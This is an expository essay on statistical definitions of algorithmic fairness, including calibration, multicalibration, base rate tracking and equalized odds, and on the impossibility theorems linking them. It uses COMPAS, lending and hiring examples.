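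A variation on Hedden's example raises a problem for calibration. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that those in room A have a 10% chance of heads and those in room B have a 30% chance. The only way to be calibrated is to score people by room. If the rooms are the same size, a predictor that ignores them will give everyone 0.2, which is too high for room A and too low for room B. Recidivism scores that ignore sex fail in the same way when they overstate women's risk. Hedden is inclined to keep calibration and give up blindness to group membership. But suppose the predictor cannot find out who is in which room. It's hard to see how it wrongs anyone by giving them all 0.2, and if it wrongs no one, Hedden's own method rules out calibration as a requirement of fairness too.

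### People who belong to many groups

Each person in Hedden's example belongs to only one group, a room, but a real defendant belongs to many, including those defined by race, sex and age. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that this undermines the usual case for calibration. Hu imagines an algorithm that gives a score of 8, meaning an 80% risk, to people in eight groups of equal size. The table shows the share of each group who turn out to be positives.

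| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, since 80% of the black people and 80% of the white people are positives. It is also calibrated by age. But it isn't calibrated by sex, because 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women are positives. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman. Her risk is 80% if we count her as white or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we count her as a woman, and 70% if we use all three facts. A judge can't tell from calibration by race which figure to believe.

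Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and it dates back to the nineteenth-century logician John Venn. Hu argues that people who say a racially calibrated score "means the same" for Jamal and Emily assume, without justification, that race is the right class for both of them. If they knew the right class for each person, they could look up the risk directly and wouldn't need calibration to reassure them.

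A score would have to be perfect to be calibrated for every possible group. If it ever errs, someone can define a group as the people it got wrong, such as everyone with a score of 0.8 who didn't reoffend, and in that group the score is far too high. But nobody could identify that group's members at a bail hearing, so a judge can hardly be blamed for ignoring it. Miscalibration is a stronger objection for groups like Emily's, whose members anyone can recognise in advance.

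Hedden could reply that he meant only unfairness to people because they belong to a particular group. Hu answers that an algorithm that combines dozens of facts doesn't treat Emily *as* a woman or *as* a white person, and that miscalibration doesn't show why her score is wrong. Hu seems right that miscalibration doesn't identify the cause, but a gap by race is still a good reason to look for it, and Hu accepts that calibration may be useful for diagnosis.

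Computer scientists have a partial solution called multicalibration, which *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues) defines as calibration within many overlapping groups at once. A developer lists the groups, looks for any group and score where the predictions are off by more than a set tolerance, corrects them, and repeats until no such errors remain.

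Emily's case shows why the search has to be repeated. Correcting for sex lowers her score from 80% to 67.5%. But this upsets the calibration by race, because 70% of black women and 65% of white women with the new score are positives. Correcting for race lowers her score to 65%, and correcting for age then raises it to 70%. The scores are now calibrated for every group defined by any combination of race, sex and age.

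Multicalibration is an improvement because it catches errors that averages hide. The London School of Economics article *Beyond average* gives the example of a model that is right on average but overconfident about users in one country. But the developer has to choose the list of groups, and groups defined by many traits may have too few members for reliable estimates. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), a paper published by Meta, reports that predictions are seldom perfectly multicalibrated in practice and proposes a way to measure how far they fall short. Multicalibration reduces Hu's problem but doesn't solve it, because learning that Emily has a disability could still change her estimated risk.

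### Hiring without calibration

Hu doubts that calibration does what its defenders claim. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, the philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that fairness requires it, because we don't require it of human decision-makers. He describes a job with 500 male and 500 female applicants. Past discrimination has kept women from getting the necessary experience, so only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. An unbiased hiring committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones, among both men and women.

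| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Share of those judged qualified who are | 162 of 194 = 84% | 18 of 66 = 27% |

The committee's verdict is much better evidence about a man than about a woman. Lippert-Rasmussen calls this a lack of calibration, though in this report's terms it is a lack of predictive parity. Yet if researchers sent the committee identical applications under male and female names, they would find no discrimination, and most people would call the procedure fair. He concludes that these three claims can't all be true:

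1. In hiring, a lack of calibration isn't unfair.
2. Hiring and sentencing don't differ in this respect.
3. In sentencing, a lack of calibration is unfair.

He tentatively replaces the third claim with a weaker one, that a lack of calibration in sentencing is unfair unless it results from a difference in base rates. He defends the second claim by rejecting several supposed differences. For instance, it can't matter that a machine scores defendants while people judge applicants, because if an algorithm and a committee reached the same verdict on every applicant, nobody could object to only one of them.

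In this example, calibration would require the committee to report that a man it judged qualified had an 84% chance of being qualified, and that a woman with an equally good application had a 27% chance. An employer who interviewed only people with a chance above 50% would then interview no women, not even the 18 qualified ones the committee had identified. Calibration would make past discrimination a reason to reject those women, which is what Hellman means by compounding an injustice.

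But the example supports blindness more than it supports calibration or equal error rates. The committee looks fair because it would treat the same application in the same way under another name. COMPAS would pass that test too, yet its error rates differ widely between groups. Lippert-Rasmussen seems to leave room for this in a later version, *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), where he suggests that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates define fairness.

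### Base rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva thinks calibration asks for too much and proposed a weaker condition in 2022, called base rate tracking. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, define it as

average score in A − base rate of A = average score in B − base rate of B

Under calibration, an algorithm should treat groups differently only as much as they really differ. If a bank's scores put the average black applicant's risk of default far above the average white applicant's, the gap between the two groups' actual default rates should be equally large.

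Any calibrated score meets this condition. In a calibrated group, a share s of the people with score s are positives, so the scores add up to the number of positives. The average score therefore equals the base rate, and both sides of the equation are zero. But a score can track base rates without being calibrated. In the worked example, a score of 0.6 for everyone in group A and 0.3 for everyone in group B would do this, because it would be 10 points too high in both groups.

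Eva gives an example of a fair but miscalibrated algorithm that scores drivers by risk. Among drivers with a score of 5%, the true risk is 2.5% for old drivers and 3.75% for young ones, so the score overstates the risk of old drivers more. At a score of 10% the error favours old drivers, and the two errors cancel out. Eva concludes that the algorithm doesn't systematically favour either age group. Hu replies that this is little comfort to an old driver with good credit, who gets an unfairly high score while old drivers with bad credit get the benefit. Hu has the stronger argument if fairness is owed to individuals, as it is in a court.

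The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a different objection. Base rate tracking requires algorithms to reflect real differences between groups, but fairness sometimes requires us to ignore them. Airports scan everyone's bags, although some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden. Eva could answer that airport staff may estimate the risks accurately and still decide to scan everyone's bags, so the example is about decisions and not scores. That answer meets the objection but makes the condition less useful to a judge, who has to decide what to do with the score.

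### Calibrated scores that wrong people

Even if fairness requires calibration, a calibrated score can be very unfair. Suppose the court in the worked example gives everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.2. Both scores match the groups' base rates, so they are calibrated. If the court detains everyone who scores above 0.4, it will detain all of group A and none of group B, purely because of their group.

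A lender can do something similar without any data on race. Imagine a bank that scores loan applicants by postcode alone. Of the 1,000 applicants in the north of the city, 10% will default, and of the 1,000 in the south, 40% will. In each area, the rate is the same for black and white applicants. The bank gives northerners a score of 0.1 and southerners 0.4, which is calibrated for both races, and uses these scores to reject everyone in the south.

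Now suppose that half the southern applicants of each race have steady jobs, and only 10% of those with steady jobs will default, compared with 70% of the rest. The bank could have asked about jobs but didn't bother. It has turned away 500 people who are as safe as the average northerner, 450 of whom would have repaid. If 800 of the southern applicants and 200 of the northern ones are black, it has also rejected 80% of black applicants and 20% of white ones.

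The solvent southerners can complain that the bank judged them by their neighbours when it could easily have judged them by their own finances. A bank could choose this score to keep out black customers, and the score would still pass a check of its calibration by race. A multicalibration check would expose the problem if its groups included people with steady jobs, because the southerners among them have a score of 0.4 and a default rate of 10%. The bank could run that check only if it had collected the information it ignored.

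Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, and suggests that fairness may also forbid using proxies. But on some of the definitions considered earlier, postcode isn't a proxy for race here, because it predicts default equally well for black and white residents. The bank's carelessness with evidence is a fault whatever the races of the people it affects.

### Scores fitted to a skewed record

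A calibration test compares scores with a record of what happened, and the record may be wrong. As Lippert-Rasmussen notes, officials know how often people are charged or convicted, not how often they reoffend.

Suppose half the people in each of two groups will commit another crime. The police arrest 60% of the offenders in the first group but only 30% of those in the second, and never arrest anyone innocent. Arrest rates will then be 30% and 15%. A score calibrated to arrests will put the first group's average risk at twice the second's, although the two groups offend equally often. A person with a score of 0.15 will have a 25% chance of committing another crime if he is in the first group and a 50% chance if he is in the second. A given score therefore means the same chance of arrest in both groups, but not the same chance of reoffending. Testing the score against arrest records won't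 reveal this, however many records there are.

Researchers can rarely measure how far a record is skewed, but a hiring experiment made this possible. Economists had sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities, varying the applicants' ages and keeping their skills comparable. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. In *The Illusion of Fairness* (2026), Sariola, Button and colleagues trained models to imitate these decisions. They knew that younger and older applicants should have had equal callback rates, which nobody could know from an employer's ordinary files.

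They first tried a common remedy, deleting from the training data older applicants who got no callback until both groups had the same callback rate. They compared the results by false positive rate, here the share of applicants without a recorded callback whom the model would have called. Measured against employers' real decisions, one type of model, a random forest, seemed to favour older applicants by about 3 percentage points.

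The researchers then repaired the record they were testing against. For each applicant, they estimated how much being young raised the chance of a callback. They moved callbacks from the young applicants who seemed to have gained most from their age to the older applicants who seemed to have lost most, until the two groups' callback rates were equal. Tested against the repaired record, the same random forest favoured young applicants by about 4 points, and a neural network trained in the same way favoured them by almost 10. When the researchers also repaired the training data, the random forest's gap fell to under 2 points.

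Sariola and colleagues did not test calibration, but a calibration test would have had the same weakness because it would have relied on the same employers' decisions. Their exact figures deserve some caution. The repaired record is an estimate, because nobody knows which applicants should have got a callback. The models were also weak. Given one applicant who got a callback and one who didn't, they ranked the pair correctly less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

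The repair also depended on the experiment, in which the researchers had made sure that age was unrelated to skill. No one can randomly assign race to defendants, so a court that suspects its arrest records are skewed would need other evidence of how much crime the police miss in each group before it could correct them.

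## Equal error rates: whether mistakes fall equally on each group

A score can mean the same thing for every group and still lead to mistakes that fall mostly on one of them. In the worked example, the PPV is the same in both groups, yet the court is four times as likely to detain a harmless person in group A as one in group B. ProPublica made this objection to COMPAS, and computer scientists soon formalized it as a condition.

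Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this condition equalized odds. It requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates in each group:

P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

F = 1 means that the system flags the person, and Y and G are the outcome and the group, as before. The equation requires the groups to have equal false positive rates when y is 0 (people who are not positives) and equal false negative rates when y is 1 (positives). The system in the worked example misses 30% of reoffenders in both groups, so it meets the condition for positives. It does not meet the condition for everyone else, because its false positive rates differ between the groups.

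A weaker condition, equal opportunity, requires only that people with the good outcome have the same chance of a favorable decision whatever their group. Borrowers who will repay must be equally likely to get a loan, and defendants who would not reoffend must be equally likely to be released on bail. In the bail case, the false positive rates must therefore be equal, but the false negative rates can differ. A perfect predictor satisfies both conditions because it makes no errors, but it violates demographic parity when base rates differ.

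### Separate thresholds and lotteries

Equalising error rates doesn't require retraining the system. Hardt and colleagues keep the score unchanged and give each group its own threshold. Suppose that in both groups of the worked example, half the flagged people have an 80% chance of reoffending and half have a 60% chance. Suppose also that the 25 riskiest unflagged people in group B each have a 20% chance. The court can equalise the false positive rates by detaining only the people at 80% in group A and everyone at 20% or above in group B.

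| | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, group A | 500 | 250 |
| Detained, group B | 200 | 225 |
| False positive rate, A and B | 30% and 7.5% | 10% and 10% |
| False negative rate, A and B | 30% and 30% | 60% and 27.5% |

The court now jails 130 people who would not reoffend instead of 210, but it releases 145 more people who would. It frees someone in group A with a 60% chance of reoffending but jails someone in group B with a 20% chance.

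These thresholds achieve equal opportunity but not equalized odds, because the false negative rates are now far apart. One threshold per group usually can't equalize both error rates, so Hardt and colleagues give each group two. The system flags everyone above the higher threshold and nobody below the lower one, and decides at random for people in between.

If the court had only the original flags to go by, it could give group B the same error rates as group A by releasing about 22 of the 200 flagged people in group B and detaining about 202 of the 800 unflagged ones, all chosen at random. It would then detain 180 more people who would not reoffend and catch no additional reoffenders. Equalized odds can force a decision-maker to judge every group as inaccurately as the one that is hardest to predict.

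Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it moves the "burden of uncertainty" from the applicants to the lender. A lender that predicts badly for a minority normally loses little, while solvent members of the minority miss out on loans. Under equalized odds, the lender loses money until its predictions improve. They estimated the cost using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups, assuming that lending was profitable when at least 82% of the borrowers with a given score would not default.

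| Lender's rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds cost the lender much more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted defaults most accurately among white people, and the lender could no longer use that extra accuracy.

### The case for equal error rates

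Someone in group A who won't reoffend has as strong a claim to freedom as someone in group B who won't. The court can't identify these people, so it will jail some from both groups. But it is hard to see why those in group A should face a 30% risk of jail and those in group B a 7.5% risk, when neither have done anything to deserve it. If people with equal claims should have equal chances, as in Broome's lotteries, the court has wronged the people in group A. The wrong seems worse if society already treats that group badly.

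Checking for equal error rates can also expose carelessness that calibration misses. The bank in the previous section rejected everyone in the south of the city because it never asked about jobs. Its scores were calibrated for both races, but it turned away 73% of the black applicants who would have repaid and 14% of such white applicants.

### Long's argument

The philosopher Robert Long argues in *Fairness in Machine Learning: Against False Positive Rate Equality as a Measure of Fairness* (2020) that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines a teacher who grades two sections of a course. Every paper deserves an A or a B, and in both sections 20% of the Bs the teacher gives are mistakes.

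| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of deserving papers wrongly given a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that students like him were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as they would have been in section 1. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about his section, because the teacher would have graded him in the same way in either. His argument runs as follows:

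1. A higher false positive rate in your group gives you no reason to wish you belonged to the other group.
2. If an inequality gives you no reason to wish that, you can't complain that it makes the procedure unfair.
3. If nobody in a group can complain of an inequality, it doesn't make the procedure unfair to that group.
4. So unequal false positive rates are not enough to make a procedure unfair to a group.

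Long says that Filbert's risk of a mistake was 20% in either section. That is the teacher's estimate once she has given a B. Filbert knows what his paper deserved, and could answer that papers deserving the same grade were misgraded 40% of the time in his section and 10% in the other. Long's better argument is that the procedure was the same in both sections. If the teacher looks only at the paper, she would have given Filbert's a B in section 1 too, and the rates differ only because the good papers in section 2 were harder to recognise.

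Filbert could take the same paper to another section of the course, but a black defendant who imagines being white can't assume that he would have the same arrest record, especially if the police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily. He may therefore have a reason to prefer being in the other group. Long would say that the defendant's complaint is about skewed arrest records, and that a court should correct those directly. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, challenge the first premise more generally. They identify conditions under which equal error rates are equivalent to what economists call envy-freeness, where nobody would rather have someone else's treatment. Under those conditions, unequal error rates give somebody a reason to want to change places.

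Long also explains why equal false positive rates seem fair. Suppose the organisers of a caving trip know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to go, but have room for only 120 of them. They should hold a lottery that gives everyone the same 20% chance of exclusion, and a lottery that excluded men more often would be unfair. The organisers can do this because they know who qualifies, but a judge doesn't know which defendants are harmless, so she can't hold a lottery among them. She can equalise their chances only by giving different treatment to defendants who seem equally dangerous.

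### Thresholds and the costs of error

Long thinks fairness depends on where a decision-maker sets the threshold, and that this should reflect how bad each kind of error is. Let p be a defendant's chance of reoffending, C₁ the cost of detaining someone who would not reoffend, and C₂ the cost of releasing someone who would. Detention has an expected cost of (1 − p)C₁ and release has an expected cost of pC₂, so detention is better when

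p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If wrongful detention is three times as bad as wrongful release, the threshold is 75%.

When errors do the same harm in each group, Long would apply one threshold to everybody. But suppose wrongful detention is as bad as wrongful release in group B, and twice as bad in group A because people in that group are more likely to lose their jobs. The threshold for detention would then be 67% for group A and 50% for group B. Long suggests that detention may well do more harm to black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher threshold for them. This justification does not depend on base rates or on balancing the error rates.

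The proposal requires someone to put numbers on very different harms. Long admits that the formula is a simplification, because needless detention may violate a person's rights as well as make them worse off, and philosophers disagree about how to weigh the risk of violating a right. An American court that openly used a different threshold for each race would also face a constitutional challenge.

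### How risk is spread within a group

Suppose the police arrest another 500 people in group A, none of whom would reoffend, and the system correctly leaves them all unflagged. The court still wrongly detains the same 150 people, but now out of 1,000 who would not reoffend instead of 500. Group A's false positive rate has fallen from 30% to 15%, although the court treats nobody differently. The PPV and the false negative rate have not changed.

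*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives a hypothetical example in which prosecutors start to enforce minor drug laws, mostly against black people who pose little risk of violence, and judges release these defendants before trial. The policy arguably harms black people, but it lowers their false positive rate, so the court's decisions look fairer.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Someone who suspects a court of favouritism wants to know whether it detains people from one group at a level of risk at which it would release people from another. The false positive rate doesn't show this, because it also depends on how many people in each group are far below the threshold for detention. The careless bank would have had the same problem if it had asked about jobs and rejected only the southerners without steady ones. It would have turned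 away 18% of the black applicants who would have repaid and 4% of the white ones. That is a quarter as many of these mistakes, but the rate for black applicants would still have been about five times the rate for white ones.

Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same effect in Broward County. They trained a model to predict arrests for violent offences. When it compared a person who was arrested again with one who was not, it ranked the pair correctly 76% of the time among black defendants and 75% among white ones. Yet the false positive rate was much higher for black defendants, 21% of whom were arrested for violence, against 12% of white defendants. The researchers could equalise the rates by grouping some low-risk and high-risk black defendants together and giving them their average score, but the model then ranked pairs of black defendants correctly only 57% of the time. A developer could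 therefore meet a target for false positive rates by making the predictions worse, which undermines the hope that such targets will lead to better data. Equalized odds is harder to satisfy this way, because such poor scores would miss far more black reoffenders than white ones.

Equalising the false positive rates with separate thresholds does harm too. If the best policy were to detain everyone with at least a 25% risk, equalising the rates would require thresholds of 31% for black defendants and 17% for white ones. (Corbett-Davies and Goel print these figures the other way round, but only this order fits their conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a standard.) The court would jail white defendants whom it should release, and it would release black defendants who are more dangerous, whose victims would mostly live in their own communities.

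### Unequal errors as a sign of unfairness

Hellman gives error rates a smaller role in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. She divides each group's false positive rate by its false negative rate, and uses the term "error ratio parity" for cases where the resulting ratios are equal. In the worked example, the ratio is 1 for group A (30% ÷ 30%) and 0.25 for group B (7.5% ÷ 30%). For COMPAS, it was 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

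Hellman starts from standards of proof. If juries convicted white defendants only when their guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, but convicted black defendants whenever they were more likely than not to be guilty, everyone would call it discrimination. She thinks a standard of proof can also be stated as a balance between wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone did this when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that strikes a different balance for each race therefore seems to apply a different standard to each.

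She then concedes that this appearance can be misleading. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a fair court would release nearly all of them, and its errors would look very different from those of a court that tried only serious suspects. The ratio depends on who comes before the court as well as on the standard the court applies. For instance, adding the 500 harmless people to group A lowers its ratio from 1 to 0.5.

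Hellman concludes that unequal ratios are a sign of possible unfairness but are not unfair in themselves. They give officials a reason to check whether the arrest data are skewed and whether the score compounds an earlier injustice, as it might if a parole board counted childhood abuse against prisoners. Long objects that almost every predictor has unequal error rates, so calling all of these predictors biased is uninformative. This objection is weaker against Hellman, who uses the ratio to decide how much effort an investigation deserves. Still, investigators can learn little about the cause from the ratio that they couldn't learn from the base rates.

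In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, the philosophers Babic and Johnson King argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people in one group relative to people in another, not on the outcomes for each group. They draw on the economist Gary Becker, who analysed discrimination as a preference that employers will sacrifice profit to satisfy. A judge who detains people from group A at a 40% risk but people from group B only at 60% seems to mind less about wrongly jailing someone from group A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness, which stands unless someone can explain the difference.

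That evidence is easy to explain away. The predictor in Hedden's coin example makes three false positives for every false negative in room A and equal numbers of each in room B, although it applies the same threshold in both. The result also depends on whether investigators compare rates or numbers of errors. In the worked example, the ratio of the rates differs between the groups, but the numbers are 150 to 150 in group A and 60 to 60 in group B, so the court strikes the same balance for both when errors are counted by number. The thresholds and the effort put into gathering information are better evidence of how much a decision-maker cares. Effort matters as well as thresholds because the careless bank used the same threshold for everyone but didn't bother to find out who had a job.

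### Worse predictions for disadvantaged groups

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that people can have moral grounds to criticise a model's predictions regardless of how they are used. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their view, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and its developers could improve it without unreasonably compromising its predictions for the advantaged group. The objection depends on why the model works badly for the disadvantaged group. If the reason is past injustice, people who accept the model are reinforcing that injustice.

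Lazar and Stone need a measure of accuracy that doesn't have the same weakness as the false positive rate. The share of people classified correctly also depends on base rates. The system in the worked example correctly classifies 70% of group A and 88% of group B, which looks like worse service for group A, but a system that flagged nobody would correctly classify 80% of group B because most people in it are harmless. Corbett-Davies and Goel's test of how often a model ranks pairs correctly is less sensitive to base rates, and by that test their model worked equally well for both races.

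The most valuable part of the account is the condition that the model could be improved at a reasonable cost. Under this condition, the bank is at fault because it could have asked about jobs, but a developer who has already used all the good evidence available is not. The condition also gives no support to the lottery that worsens decisions about group B without improving any about group A. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) objects that the account is incomplete, because two crime-forecasting algorithms can spread harm unevenly under the same unjust conditions and still seem morally different. The paper considers this especially troubling when forecasts rely on historical crime data shaped by injustice.

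### When being flagged brings help

The American law professor Sandra Mayson tests all these views with a hypothetical case in which officials use COMPAS to decide who gets beneficial services, such as help finding work, rather than who goes to jail. The score still produces more false positives among black people, but the people it wrongly flags now get help they didn't need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the disparity no longer seems unfair to black people.

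If COMPAS scores were used to decide who gets help instead of who goes to jail, any complaint would come from people who needed help and didn't get it. In ProPublica's data, these would more often be white people, because COMPAS had a higher false negative rate for them. The same error rates that seemed unfair to black defendants would then seem unfair to white defendants.

Equalized odds treats the two uses alike, requiring both error rates to be equal across groups in each. Equal opportunity can adapt, provided that someone first decides who has a claim to the benefit. For bail, those are the people who won't reoffend, and for services they are the people who will reoffend without them. Long argues from a similar case, in which officials give cash to people at high risk of arrest. To equalise the false positive rates, they would have to set a higher threshold for black people, and so deny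 some of them money that equally risky white people received. Long's own approach avoids this by setting the same threshold for everyone, which is 10% if leaving out someone who needs help is nine times as bad as helping someone who doesn't.

Hellman's ratio is the same in both uses, and skewed arrest data would be worth investigating in either. But on Babic and Johnson King's approach, a high ratio of false positives to false negatives would now suggest more concern for black people instead of less. Nobody can infer an attitude from the ratio without knowing what happens to the people flagged.

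Lazar and Stone's view still applies fairly well here, although the case seems hardest for them because they criticise predictions independently of their effects. In the worked example, 150 people in group A who don't need help would get it, and 150 who do need it would go without. A more accurate model would send the help to the right people, just as it would keep harmless people out of jail. Poor predictions for a disadvantaged group are therefore a fault whether the model is used to give help or to jail people, whereas a high false positive rate is a serious complaint only when being flagged does harm.

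The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a broader argument in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a vague connection with what happens to people, so anyone assessing its harms has to study the organisation that uses it. Mayson's case supports him on error rates, but it doesn't show that everything about a score's fairness depends on its use, since a score that means different things for different races would mislead a social worker as well as a judge.

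In practice the same score often serves several purposes, as Paul Zilly's sentencing showed. An auditor who had approved COMPAS for assigning services would have needed to check its error rates again before a judge used it to send anyone to prison, because its mistakes would then do different harm.

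## Why the fairness criteria cannot all be met at once

Within months of *Machine Bias*, researchers proved that even a better score could almost never satisfy both Northpointe and ProPublica. It would have to be equally reliable for each race and have the same error rates for each. The proofs take a few lines of algebra, but people still disagree about what they mean for fairness.

### An equation that links the measures

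The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova connected the base rate, the PPV and both error rates in a single equation, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). It follows from the counts in any group of N people with base rate p:

1. The group contains pN positives, and the system flags all of them except those it misses. It therefore correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) people, where FNR is the false negative rate.
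2. For each person it correctly flags, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. With a PPV of 70%, there are three wrong flags for every seven correct ones.
3. Multiplying these quantities gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who are not positives gives the false positive rate, FPR.

N cancels out, which leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In group A of the worked example, the false positive rate is 1 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 30%. In group B, it is 1/4 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 7.5%. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the fourfold difference comes entirely from the base rates.

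The court can equalise any two of the three measures, but the third will then differ:

| Measures equalised | FPR, A and B | FNR, A and B | PPV, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR (the original system) | 30% and 7.5% | 30% and 30% | 70% and 70% |
| FPR and FNR | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% | 70% and 37% |
| PPV and FPR | 7.5% and 7.5% | 82.5% and 30% | 70% and 70% |

If the court gives group B the same error rates as group A, it flags 140 of B's reoffenders and 240 people who don't reoffend, so group B's PPV is 140 of 380, or about 37%. To equalise the PPVs and false positive rates instead, the court could detain only a random quarter of the people flagged in group A, but it would then release more than 400 of that group's 500 reoffenders.

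All three measures can match if the base rates are equal. They can also match if the system never flags a harmless person, because the PPV is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups. This holds even if the system misses half the reoffenders in each group, but in the worked example, 33% of unflagged people in group A would then reoffend, compared with 11% in group B. *The impossibility of “fairness”* (2017) defines a stricter condition, which this system would fail, that unflagged people must also be equally likely to be positives in each group.

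The equation helps test Northpointe's claim that the gap in COMPAS's errors was a natural consequence of unbiased scoring. In ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate for black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. With equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, the ratio would still have been 1.6, or slightly higher with Barenstein's corrected base rates. The base rates therefore explain most of the gap. Most of the rest arose because COMPAS missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones, which tends to happen when one group has higher scores and both have the same threshold.

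### Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's theorem

Chouldechova's equation is about flags. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within groups.
- People who are not positives have the same average score in each group.
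- Positives have the same average score in each group.

The last two conditions carry the idea of equal error rates over to scores. The proof uses x for the average score of people who are not positives and y for the average score of positives:

1. As explained earlier, the average score in a calibrated group equals the base rate, p.
2. The average score is also a mixture of x and y, weighted by the size of each class, so (1 − p)x + py = p.
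3. Rearranging gives x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p).
4. If the groups share x and y but differ in p, this can be true of both only if 1 − y is zero. Then y = 1 and x = 0.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so these averages mean that every positive has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. If the prediction is imperfect and the base rates differ, the score must violate at least one of the three conditions.

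In the worked example, calibrated scores would be 0.7 for everyone flagged, 0.3 for unflagged people in group A and 0.075 for those in group B. People who will not reoffend would then have an average score of 0.42 in group A and 0.12 in group B.

Stewart, Eva and colleagues proved that replacing calibration with a weaker condition, base rate tracking, doesn't remove the conflict. Let x be the average score of people without the predicted outcome and y the average score of people with it. If x and y are the same in both groups, the gap between the groups' average scores is y − x times the gap between their base rates. Base rate tracking requires these two gaps to be equal, so if the base rates differ, y − x must be 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, prediction must again be perfect.

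Raghavan (2024) explains in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that even nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. COMPAS had neither, and by Northpointe's own analysis it ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender only about 70% of the time.

Raghavan also stresses that the limit is mathematical, so faster computers won't remove it, and that it applies to human decision-makers too. A judge who estimates risk herself faces the same conflict, though it is harder to see because she doesn't write down a number for each defendant. This weakens one argument against risk scores. In a brief to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court about bail in Philadelphia, opponents of the scores pointed out that no technical method can reconcile the different measures of racial fairness.

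### Adding demographic parity

Researchers found such conflicts long before COMPAS. Smola and Smola (2026) trace them in *The Pokémon Theorem* to the 1960s and 1970s, when several researchers proposed definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once.

They also prove that when base rates differ, any two of three families of criteria conflict:

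| Criteria combined | Result when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Equal error rates and calibration | The score must be perfect |
| Equal error rates and demographic parity | The score must be useless |
| Calibration and demographic parity | No score can meet both |

The last result is easy to see, because calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, while demographic parity at every threshold makes the averages equal each other. As for the second, the share of a group that the system flags is

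p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR

If two groups have the same false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) but different reoffending rates (p), the system can flag the same share of each group only if 1 − FNR equals FPR. It would then flag people who would not reoffend at the same rate as people who would, so its flags would not help the court tell them apart.

*Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions* (Defrance and De Bie, 2025) identifies which combinations of common fairness definitions can be met at once. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim treat demographic parity and predictive parity as two ends of a range. Where a decision should fall on that range depends on which causal routes from the protected trait to the outcome count as a business necessity. This makes the choice easier to describe, but courts and legislators still have to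 decide what is necessary.

### Counterfactual fairness

The causal criterion gives developers a way to choose, but an algorithm that meets it usually violates the statistical ones, although Kusner and colleagues thought it would avoid the conflict between them. In *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), the philosopher Fabian Beigang proves that under certain conditions, a counterfactually fair algorithm must violate both equalized odds and predictive parity. One of these conditions, called faithfulness, is that the effects of different causal routes don't cancel out exactly.

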